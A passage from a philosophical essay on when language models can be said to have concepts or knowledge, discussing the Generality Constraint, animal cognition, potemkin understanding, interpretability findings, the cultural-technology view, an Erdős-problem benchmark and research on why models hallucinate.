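Different evidence counts against each attribution. If the model gives different numbers when we reword the question, we should doubt that it knows the rule. If it states the rule but accepts a poem with lines of 6, 7 and 5 syllables as a haiku, we should doubt that it has the concept. But the model may just have miscounted, because models receive words as chunks of text, not sounds. We can check by writing the number of syllables next to each line. If the model then rejects the poem, it probably had trouble counting, but if it still accepts the poem, it isn't using the rule it stated.

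### The Generality Constraint

Gareth Evans answered Quine's challenge to tacit knowledge with a tiny language of ten names and ten predicates. He thought that concepts must recombine as freely as the words of that language. According to his Generality Constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), if someone can think that *a* is F, she must also be able to think that *a* is G, for any property G she has a concept of, and that *b* is F, for any other thing *b* she can think about. Someone who can think about n things and has concepts of m properties can therefore have n × m thoughts of this kind.

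Someone who can think "this poem is a haiku" and "that letter is sad" must also be able to think "this poem is sad" and "that letter is a haiku". If she couldn't, we would have no reason to say that her thought about the poem contained a separate concept of a haiku. Philosophers disagree about how far this requirement extends, such as whether she must also be able to think that Julius Caesar is a prime number. *The generality of particular thought* rejects two arguments for a strong version of the requirement and defends a weaker version.

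One way to test whether a language model has certain concepts is to see whether it can draw inferences from an unfamiliar combination of them. If we tell it that a certain letter is a haiku, it should conclude that the letter is very short. Producing new combinations of words is a weaker test, because a program that shuffles nouns and adjectives can easily do that too.

The constraint also concerns what someone can think, not what she believes. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it often failed to name the tower when asked about towers in Rome. This failure doesn't violate the constraint if the model can still reason correctly when given the sentence "Rome has a tower called the Eiffel Tower".

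### Criteria for animals

Researchers who study animals have had to find evidence for concepts that doesn't depend on language. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought no such evidence could exist. A dog can tell cats from other animals, but he held that having the concept of a cat also requires many beliefs about cats and an understanding that one's beliefs might be false, which he thought required language.

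Even without accepting Davidson's view, we can say that telling things apart isn't enough for having a concept. In 1958 E.O. Wilson and two colleagues reported that ants recognise dead nestmates by chemicals such as oleic acid and carry them to a refuse pile. When the researchers dabbed the chemicals on living ants, other ants carried the struggling ants away too. Ants normally sort the dead from the living correctly, but a concept of death doesn't seem to explain how.

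Allen and Hauser (1991) used concepts as a test case for describing animals in mental terms without excessive anthropomorphism. Colin Allen's *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999) then proposed a stricter test. On this test, we may reasonably attribute a concept of Xs to an animal if it systematically tells some Xs from some other things, can detect some of its own mistakes, and gets better at telling them apart as a result. Allen offered the test as evidence for a concept, not as a definition of one. He argued that only an internal representation could explain how the animal detects its mistakes, because the animal must compare its response with something other than its current perception.

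Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels also require a representation that stays stable across different stimuli. In *Animal minds and the possession of concepts* (2007), they distinguish conceptual representations from propositional ones, which represent whole facts. On this view, an animal might have concepts without the kind of beliefs we express in sentences. They argue that grey parrots and apes use conceptual representations. Alex, a grey parrot trained by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, could name either the colour or the shape of the same object, depending on which she asked about.

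Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It explained the scheme correctly, failed to produce a rhyme when it had to use the scheme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme. They take this combination to show that GPT-4o doesn't understand the concept, but Allen counts detecting one's own mistakes as part of the evidence that one has a concept.

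The remaining part of Allen's test is whether noticing a mistake helps the model do better next time. We could ask it to write two sets of verses in the same conversation, and to check the rhymes in the first set before writing the second. For comparison, we could give it an unrelated task between the sets instead. If checking the rhymes made no difference to the second set, the model's ability to recognise rhymes would seem to be separate from its ability to produce them.

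### Can there be knowledge without concepts?

On the usual view, someone knows that a haiku has 5, 7 and 5 syllables only if she believes it, and she can't believe it without the concepts of a haiku and a syllable. A parrot that repeats the sentence doesn't believe anything about poetry. But a child who has learned the rule and never read a haiku seems to know it. She understands the concept well enough to wonder whether a poem is a haiku, though she may not be able to write one. So knowing a fact seems to require some grasp of the concepts involved, but not the mastery that would explain success in recognizing or writing haiku.

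Tacit knowledge may require even less than this, since it takes only an internal structure that corresponds to a rule and guides behaviour. A program could have a syllable counter built into the way it composes poems, so that it writes perfect haikus but can't tell whether anyone else's poem is a haiku. Tacit knowledge of the rule would explain its poems, but we would have little reason to credit it with the concept of a haiku.

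The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) mentions Jacob Beck's argument that pigeons represent quantities without having concepts of them. Pigeons can compare two quantities only if the ratio between them is large enough. Suppose a pigeon can tell 38 pecks from 50 and 40 from 50, but not 38 from 40. If it had concepts of these numbers, it should be able to recombine them and think that 38 is less than 40. Since it can't, its representations don't satisfy the Generality Constraint, although they still help to explain its choices.

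### Correct definitions and wrong examples

We usually accept a good definition as evidence that a person has a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues explain why with some simple mathematics. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives each relevant text x the value 1 if the text is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let F be the set of all the interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a keystone if getting all of them right guarantees the correct interpretation:

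if f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Suppose we have 20 poems to label as "haiku" or "not a haiku". There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to label them all. People use only a few of these, based on concepts such as "5-7-5", "5-8-5" or "any short poem about nature", so a handful of well-chosen poems will show which concept someone has. If a system might use any of the million, then after it labels five poems correctly, there are still 2¹⁵, or 32,768, ways it might label the other fifteen.

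Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases. The models first defined each concept, then had to classify examples, write new ones under constraints, and edit texts to fit or not fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

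The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified about 27% of the examples, whereas guessing would have misclassified 50%. The published rate is 55% because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 100%. The models also failed on 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks.

They then tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, like the person who writes 5-8-5 haikus. They asked a model for an example or a counterexample of a concept, and later asked it whether its own text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, in under 2%. A single wrong concept can't explain GPT-4o's contradictory answers, but o3-mini might have been applying a consistent interpretation.

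But o3-mini did no better than the other models in a broader test. Each model wrote new questions based on exam questions it had answered correctly, then answered them and graded its own answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time on average, and 33% of the time for o3-mini. In one case, Claude correctly stated that people who share great-grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins. But when the researchers asked Claude to grade this answer, it marked the answer wrong.

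The researchers argue from examples that people who understand the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they don't report how often people make them on the same tasks. Some of the answers counted as correct are also debatable, because behavioural scientists had to judge which posts from a Reddit forum showed a particular bias. The tests of whether a model contradicts itself avoid that problem. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

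Even so, the results are evidence against inferring that a model has a concept just because it can define it. The abstract of a 2026 talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, suggests more generally that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. If so, passing a test designed for people may not show that a model has the concept being tested.

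### Comparing models' categories with ours

Other researchers have looked for concepts in models' internal representations. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's LLaMA3-70B a reverse dictionary task, in which it had to supply the word for a description such as "Earth's natural satellite". It gave the exact word 79.5% of the time with one example of the task in its prompt, and 89.5% of the time with 24 examples.

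They also tested whether the model was just copying. In one version, the prompt paired a description with a meaningless symbol, then asked for the word that fitted the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the symbol. As the researchers added correct examples for other concepts, it gave the right word more often. The examples for some concepts therefore affected how the model handled another, which we wouldn't expect if it stored each concept as a separate entry in a table.

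Xu and colleagues then measured how similar the model's internal states were for each pair of concepts and compared these tables of similarities across prompts with different numbers of examples. The table for one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the table for 120 examples, and by 24 examples the correlation had reached 0.97. The model seemed to relate the concepts in much the same way whatever examples the prompt contained.

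These relations also partly matched human judgements. On a standard list of word pairs, the model's similarities correlated with people's ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. When people chose the odd one out from three objects, the model's similarities predicted their choice 52% of the time, versus 33% by guessing.

Other models did better on language and reasoning tasks the more closely their similarities matched those of LLaMA3-70B, with a correlation of 0.83. But larger models with more training tend to be better at many things, so this doesn't show that the shared structure causes better performance. To test that, researchers would have to change the relations between concepts inside a model and see whether its reasoning changed as expected.

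Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, extracted the items' vectors from more than 40 models, and used an algorithm to group similar vectors. At the best layer of a typical model, the groups scored about 0.55 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match with human categories). BERT, with only 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching some models a hundred times larger.

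Within categories, the models matched people much less well. People consider robins more typical birds than penguins. Shani and colleagues tested whether the vector for "robin" was also closer than the vector for "penguin" to the one for "bird". For most models that generate text, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.15 at the input layer, and it was generally even weaker at the layers that separated the categories best.

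They also compared how efficiently models and people group things, by adding two costs:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group).

The first term is the number of bits that an item's group, C, gives us about which item, X, it is. If we divide eight items into two groups of four, this is log₂8 − log₂4 = 1 bit. The second term is high when a group contains very different items, and β sets its weight in the total. The total was lower for the models' groups than for human categories, and the researchers concluded that models lose subtle distinctions in exchange for efficiency. But the comparison is biased towards the models, because the distances are between a model's own vectors and the grouping algorithm works by making such distances small. The model's groups should therefore do better than categories that people made for other purposes.

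The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different tasks and measures. Xu and colleagues gave a model descriptions and examples, while Shani and colleagues used models' vectors for the items' names. Typicality also matters for only some explanations. A model may have the concept of a bird in the sense that explains why it counts penguins as birds, but not in the sense that would explain why someone asked to imagine a bird thinks of a robin.

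### Concepts as roles in a network

Both studies look for concepts in the relations between representations. The idea behind this approach is conceptual role theory, the philosophical view that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend this view in *Meaning without reference in large language models*.

One of their examples is the postage stamp. We think of a small piece of paper, but we can also imagine stamps made of glass, stamps larger than a house, or scents that intelligent ants leave on their letters. These are all stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter so that it will be delivered. The concept therefore depends on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards became a form of payment, we knew immediately that we could buy stamps with them.

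Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that learns to use words by listening in on a conversation between two people on land. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so it can't tell which object the word "coconut" refers to. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn meanings. Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus lacks part of the concept but may have other parts. People had the concept of water before they discovered it was H₂O, and the discovery enriched that concept.

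If they are right, we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to settle which concepts it has. It isn't enough to point out that the model learned from text or that it predicts the next token. They think that text can teach a model these relations because people's concepts shaped the text, just as we can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity shapes them. But a model may not recover whatever produced its data. For example, the network that predicted orbits so well didn't readily use Newton's law.

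Some critics accept that inferences matter but think a network of relations needs to connect to the world somewhere. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferential roles depend on some interaction with the world. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes a reply by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. They argue that we can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because we belong to a community with a history of using his name, and that models trained on that community's texts might refer to him in the same way.

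Another difficulty arises if every relation contributes to a concept. Learning anything new about letters would then slightly change someone's concept of a stamp, and no two people would have quite the same concepts. This would make explanations hard to generalise from one system to another. We can avoid this by requiring only that two systems share the relations that matter for what we want to explain. If we want to explain how they sort haikus, these include the relation between the concept of a haiku and syllables, but probably not its relation to the poet Bashō.

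### What researchers would need to find inside a model

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make the demand for internal evidence more specific by distinguishing three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it connects different appearances of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding when it connects things into facts, and principled understanding when it connects facts through a principle.

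To show that a model understands a concept, researchers must find a feature inside the model that responds to all the ways something can appear. One such feature in Claude 3 Sonnet became active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. Because the feature might have stood for bridges or famous landmarks in general, the researchers also checked that only the Golden Gate Bridge activated it strongly, and that it affected what the model wrote. With the feature amplified, the model answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when someone asked for the food with the most calories at McDonald's.

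We could look for the concept of a haiku in the same way. A feature for haikus should respond to haikus in English and Japanese but not to limericks, and amplifying it should make the model's writing more like a haiku. Researchers find many features with sparse autoencoders, separate networks used to break up a model's activity into interpretable parts. But Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that these networks sometimes pick up statistical artefacts instead of features the model uses.

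State-of-the-world understanding requires links between features, such as a link from the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to the one for San Francisco. Othello-GPT's record of the board provides evidence of a more flexible form of this understanding, because the links change during a game. Beckmann and Queloz therefore treat concepts as more basic than knowledge of facts, much as the usual view of belief does.

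Principled understanding requires an algorithm that works for a whole class of cases. Neel Nanda and colleagues found one in a small network trained on addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on others. After much more training, it suddenly became almost perfect on sums it had never seen.

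When the researchers analysed the network, they found that it represented numbers as angles. For a chosen whole number k, it turned each number a into the angle 2πka/113 and combined the angles for a and b with the standard formula

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

In effect, it scored each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is the right answer. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score about 0.998, so they are hard to tell apart. Larger values of k separate neighbours better but give high scores to wrong answers elsewhere. The network added the scores from five values of k, so that only the right answer scored highly on all of them. By disabling parts of the network, the researchers showed that this algorithm had developed gradually alongside the memorised examples and had then replaced them.

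Beckmann and Queloz warn that such tidy algorithms aren't typical of language models, which usually combine several mechanisms. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses one mechanism that estimates the sum at around 92 and others that work out its last digit, and together they give 95. To say which sport Michael Jordan plays, it uses one pathway that makes sports in general more likely and another that links Jordan to basketball. In tests of logical reasoning, researchers have found a mechanism that handles the logic correctly but is overridden by others that respond to whether the statements sound plausible.

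Parallel mechanisms could explain why a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. One mechanism might produce definitions and another examples, or stronger mechanisms might override the one that applies the definition. This is only a conjecture about the potemkin results, but researchers could test it by disabling whatever produces the correct definition and checking whether the model also gets worse at recognising examples.

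### Does "concept" name one kind of thing?

The philosopher Edouard Machery would not expect a single mechanism behind a concept even in people. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), he argued that psychologists use the word "concept" for several different things. It can mean a prototype that summarises the typical features of a category, a set of remembered examples, or a theory about what makes something belong to the category. He thought a person often has all of these for the same category and uses them in different mental processes. Because they have so little in common, most of what we learn about one will not be true of the others. Machery concluded that psychologists should stop using the word "concept" in their theories.

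Three people might recognise haikus in different ways. Ann counts syllables, Ben compares each poem with haikus he remembers, and Cath looks for a short poem about nature that mentions a season. They agree about most haikus in an anthology. But if we show them a 5-7-5 poem about a tax return, Ann will accept it, Cath will reject it, and Ben's answer will depend on which poems he has read. We couldn't have predicted these responses from knowing only that each of them has the concept of a haiku.

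Daniel Weiskopf, who defended psychological models that don't describe the brain, replied that concepts can belong to one functional kind despite having different structures. Ann, Ben and Cath can all understand the phrase "a haiku about a dishwasher", infer that a poem described as a haiku will be short, and learn more about haikus from a book. Theories of reasoning and language need a name for whatever plays this role in thought.

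Weiskopf's reply works for explanations of what the three have in common, but Machery's objection still holds for explanations of where they differ. The objection is more serious for language models. Psychologists have at least a short list of structures that a human concept might have, and years of experiments on how each one behaves. If a model uses dozens of overlapping mechanisms to handle haikus, we don't yet have such a list, and the mechanisms may not work together well enough to play the role Weiskopf describes.

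### How much depends on the mechanism

A concept attribution can be informative before anyone has found the mechanism. If we say a model has the concept of a haiku, we can work out what it should do with an unfamiliar poem, a missing line or an odd request, and it might fail at any of these. By our four questions for judging attributions, this is more informative than saying the model knows that a haiku has 5, 7 and 5 syllables, which leads us to expect little beyond correct statements of the rule. In this respect, concept attributions depend less on a known mechanism than knowledge attributions do.

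It is harder to check whether a model has the concept than whether it knows the rule. We can test knowledge of the rule fairly thoroughly by asking about it in many ways, but nobody can test a model on every poem, so attributing the concept is mostly extrapolation. With people, we can extrapolate from a few answers because their misunderstandings are limited and regular. The potemkin results suggest that we can't assume this about models.

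Knowing the mechanism could justify the extrapolation. There are 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113) for the network that learned modular addition. Someone who had tested 500 of them could infer only that the network would probably do well on similar sums, but someone who understood the algorithm could explain why the rest should come out right too. Nobody has a comparable account of how a language model recognises a haiku, so we have good reason to rely on the attribution only for poems like those we have already tried.

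## Explaining by the kind of system a language model is

We can often predict what something will do once we know what kind of thing it is. A walker who recognises a bush as deadly nightshade won't eat its berries, even though nobody has tested them. People explain language models this way when they say a model gets a fact right because it works like a library, or gets one wrong because it is a next-word predictor. We can give such an explanation without knowing how the model produces its answers, and we could use it to predict what the model will do in cases nobody has tried.

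### Wine, water and thermostats

L.A. Paul's 2026 article on instrumental knowledge groups language models with animals. This classification depends on the level of description, since things that are alike at one level can differ at another. Wine and water are both liquids, but they differ in chemical composition. If someone knocks over a glass of either, the fact that it's a liquid explains why the tablecloth is wet. If someone leaves a glass of each outside when it is two degrees below freezing, the water will turn to ice and the wine won't, and we have to mention the alcohol to explain why.

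Similarly, a language model, a rat and a person with a television remote may all use an instrument successfully without understanding why it works. We can group them together at that level of description, even though each of them does it differently.

Paul's category excludes thermostats. A thermostat reliably turns on the heating when the room gets cold, but Paul's conditions also require an instrumental belief, and we gain little by attributing one to a device that does one thing in response to one change. Dennett was willing to attribute very simple beliefs even to thermostats. If Paul's category were that wide, putting language models in it would tell us hardly anything about them.

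The category helps explain why different systems go wrong in similar ways. If someone reprograms the remote, the viewer will press the button that used to work. A rat will keep pressing a lever for a while after an experimenter disconnects it from the food. A model without a search tool, asked who a country's head of state is, will name someone who died last week. All three use a method that used to work without understanding why it worked, so they don't expect it to fail when conditions change.

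Attributing knowledge to both a rat and a language model doesn't explain how they differ. The rat eventually stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers pellets, while the model will go on naming a leader who has died. Even rats that behave alike may do so for different reasons. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported that they had trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after eating the pellets. These rats later pressed the lever less in a test where it delivered nothing. But Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing, apparently out of habit. Before the illness, "the rat knows how to get pellets" would have fitted both groups. It is hard even to say what would correspond to the pellets for a language model.

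Goddu and colleagues think that language models don't belong in the same category as animals, because language models are models and not agents. Anyone who agrees needs another category that can explain what language models get right.

### Cultural technologies

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a cultural technology, a way of passing on what people have learned, like writing, printing and libraries. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik et al., 2025) also compares them to markets. A buyer who sees the price of copper rise can use less of it without knowing that a mine has flooded, because the price summarises what many other people know. A language model likewise summarises an enormous body of writing in a form that people can use. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier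 applicants. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a co-author, has also described language models as less like minds than like a new form of information retrieval, and calls the general idea "Gopnikism" (Shalizi, 2025).

On this view, a model correctly says that the garden Koraku-en is in Okayama because people who knew where it is wrote about it. This explains how the answer can be right when the model has never had any contact with the garden, which "the model knows where it is" does not explain.

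From this view, Farrell and colleagues also predict that models will be most accurate in situations that come up often in their training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi explain that a statistical model trained to do well on average will sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Suppose 90% of questions are common and 10% are rare. A change that raises accuracy by 2 points on the common questions and lowers it by 15 on the rare ones still raises average accuracy by 0.3 points (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 15 = 0.3). Farrell and Shalizi add that a model may give no sign that it is dealing with a rare case.

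Farrell and colleagues' account of false answers is less convincing. They write that models have no conception of truth and simply sample text. But Claude 3.5 Haiku was sampling text both when it named Michael Jordan's sport and when it declined to name one for an invented person, so sampling can't explain the difference. Farrell and colleagues could reply that human raters trained the model to decline in such cases. That may well be right, but something in the model still has to distinguish those cases from the ones it answers.

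### New sentences and new names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald use "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and photocopiers, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's writing can have meaning only because people meant something by the texts it learned from. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the comparison isn't undermined by the fact that language models write new sentences, whereas libraries and photocopiers only reproduce texts.

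The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet, even if the wind blew the page into the machine, because the original author was writing about him. Lederman and Mahowald then imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. From "Shakespeare was born in 1564" it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it means something because the name comes from texts about Plato and the program preserves the sentence's structure. A program that picks every word at random might print the same sentence by luck, but Lederman and Mahowald think it would then mean no more than marks made by wind in sand.

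They argue that language models are more like the name-swapping program. Models trained on intelligible text mostly write intelligible text, but they would write gibberish if trained on that instead. A model's sentences can therefore inherit both the meanings of the words and the way they fit together. This explains how a new sentence can be meaningful without attributing any beliefs to the model that wrote it.

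Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, make up a name for the person, and write a description using that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became involved with the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though no text in the training data had used it for him. In their other example, a model draws a new picture from typed characters, names its parts, and uses those names to describe it. Nobody could have referred to these parts earlier, because the picture didn't exist.

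Someone who holds the library view has to find a person whose intentions give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- *The people who rated the model's answers in training.* But they expect that a base model without this training could also do the task.
- *The developers.* The maker of a thermometer intends any number it shows to stand for a temperature, including one nobody has ever thought about. But developers might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and its names would seem to refer just as well.
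- *The user who wrote the prompt.* But a machine that generates prompts at random might produce the same one.
- *The readers.* This is the most promising candidate, but it threatens to include too much. If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

If models have intentions, they can introduce names the way people do. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the examples are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as interpretationists understand these. They also mention that one could avoid this conclusion by denying that the new names refer to anything.

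We lose little by denying this if we only want to explain what the model does, since whether "Marion Starlight" really refers to Robespierre makes no difference to the words that come next. But if the model keeps using the name for one man, we still have to explain that behaviour. If we ask whether Marion Starlight was a lawyer, the model should say yes, because Robespierre was. We can predict this by saying that the model takes the two to be the same person. We couldn't predict it by saying only that the model passes on what people have written, because nobody had written about Marion Starlight. A defender could add that the model keeps track of which name goes with which body of writing, but that would make it more like a librarian than a library.

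### Problems that nobody had solved

Results from September 2026 cast further doubt on the comparison. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues. For a benchmark, Bloom chose 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof.

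Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, tested five models on 68 problems (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five problems. It disproved one in all six attempts and proved another in all four, but solved two others in only one of three attempts each.

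Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026, so the model could not have copied one from its training text. It had no internet access either. People and AI systems have solved more of them since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks progress on the benchmark, counted 17 by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

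A defender of the library view can reply that a library may contain a discovery that no reader has made yet. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's disease, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, often have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of papers didn't refer to each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients. Farrell and colleagues said in 2025 that models might find connections of this kind, including patterns that no single person could see. The benchmark gives each model an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, and Astra's proofs may combine methods already in print.

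But it was Swanson who connected the papers in the library. If Astra connected results that nobody had put together before, comparing it to a library doesn't explain how. Human mathematicians also build proofs from published methods, so finding familiar methods in Astra's proofs wouldn't show that it works more like a library than a mathematician.

The defender might also give Lean some of the credit. Because Lean rejects steps that don't follow, a system can make many bad guesses and still end up with a correct proof. This weakens the inference from "Astra produced a proof" to "Astra could tell that the proof was correct", but it doesn't explain how Astra found the proof. If a proof takes 50 steps and there are ten possible moves at each, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences to try. Lean can detect invalid steps, but not valid steps that don't help complete the proof, so something in Astra must have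 made its guesses far better than random.

The failures don't give the library view much support either, although it predicts that models will do worst on what is new. People had also failed to solve these problems, some of them for decades. Astra may have failed on some of the problems because the budget ran out before it could write up a good idea in Lean, which can be a huge task. After an OpenAI model resolved another of Erdős's problems in an 18-page proof, the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

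Saying that Astra knows how to do research mathematics doesn't explain why it solved these five problems either. But it does lead us to expect some success on other unsolved problems, which we wouldn't expect from a system that could only retrieve. Since Astra failed to solve most of the problems on the list, we should expect this success to be patchy.

### What follows from learning to predict text

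*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) showed that the category "next-word predictor", uninformative on its own, becomes much more informative when we specify the kind of text the model learned to predict.

McCoy and colleagues start from the problem that a system developed to solve, as biologists often do. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, related birds that rely much less on buried seeds. The problem for a language model in pretraining is to predict internet text. McCoy and colleagues inferred that models should do better when the task is common in such text, when the correct answer is probable text, and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable. They expected this even for tasks in which probability should be irrelevant.

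Decoding a shift cipher is one such task. The model has to move every letter back by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "Jryy" becomes "Well". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. The size of the shift mattered too. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12, because people use it to hide things like puzzle answers. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

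Bayes' theorem shows how a probable wrong answer can win:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer).

Suppose the model's imperfect reading of the letters favours the correct word over a more common word by 4 to 1, but the common word is ten times as probable in English. Together these favour the wrong word by 10 to 4. A perfect reading would rule out the wrong word however common it was. The training task therefore explains which mistakes a model will make if it makes any, but not why it fails to read the letters perfectly. McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the models made some mistakes.

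They found the same pattern in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When they asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The explanation from the training task predicts this difference. If we instead say that GPT-4 knew, or didn't know, how to multiply by a fraction and add a number, we should expect it to get both problems right or both wrong.

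These figures are out of date. In 2024 McCoy and his colleagues repeated their tests on o1, an OpenAI model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate when the answer or the task was probable, and it needed less reasoning in those cases. A current assistant that can run code may not have to decode the letters itself, since a few lines of Python can do it.

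McCoy and colleagues considered only next-word prediction and left posttraining for later, on the grounds that pretraining takes up much more of a model's training. The results for o1 suggest that a different kind of training afterward can weaken the effects of pretraining, so "next-word predictor" becomes a less informative category as developers do more of this later training.

### Why models state falsehoods

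In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also explain models' errors by how developers train and test them. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Saying that the model doesn't know his birthday explains why the dates were wrong, but not why it answered anyway.

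Kalai and colleagues begin with pretraining, and compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can do this sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes something false, V is the set of valid statements, and E is the set of plausible false ones. The sorting rule accepts any statement the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and err_sort is how often the rule is wrong on a test that is half valid statements and half random false ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the accepted statements' total probability under the model and their total probability in the training text.

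A simple example is a birthday that never appeared in training. If we ignore leap years, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information might give each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the right date, which makes up half the test, so err_sort is 1/2. The rule accepts no statements, so δ is 0. By the formula, the model must be wrong at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or about 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

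A model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know". But that answer is rare in the training text, so δ would be large, and the model would be bad at the task it is pretrained on.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. These birthdays are in the training text, but the share of facts that appear only once lets us estimate how many are missing from it. Similarly, if a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them were the only ones of their species, the chance that the next bird will belong to a species not yet recorded is about 20%. Alan Turing and I.J. Good developed this way of estimating what is missing from a sample.

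Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already proved a bound of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) adds further bounds and sets out the assumptions behind the earlier result. One assumption is that the model cannot distinguish unseen statements that are more likely to be true from those that are less likely. This is reasonable for birthdays, which follow no pattern, but not for sums, since a model that has learned to add can correctly answer sums it has never seen. *Innovation* also notes that one form of the earlier bound is uninformative once the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

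Posttraining could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer would score 0.3 points on average if it guessed and none if it declined. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the model would do better to decline. Training models to score well on the usual tests therefore teaches them to guess.

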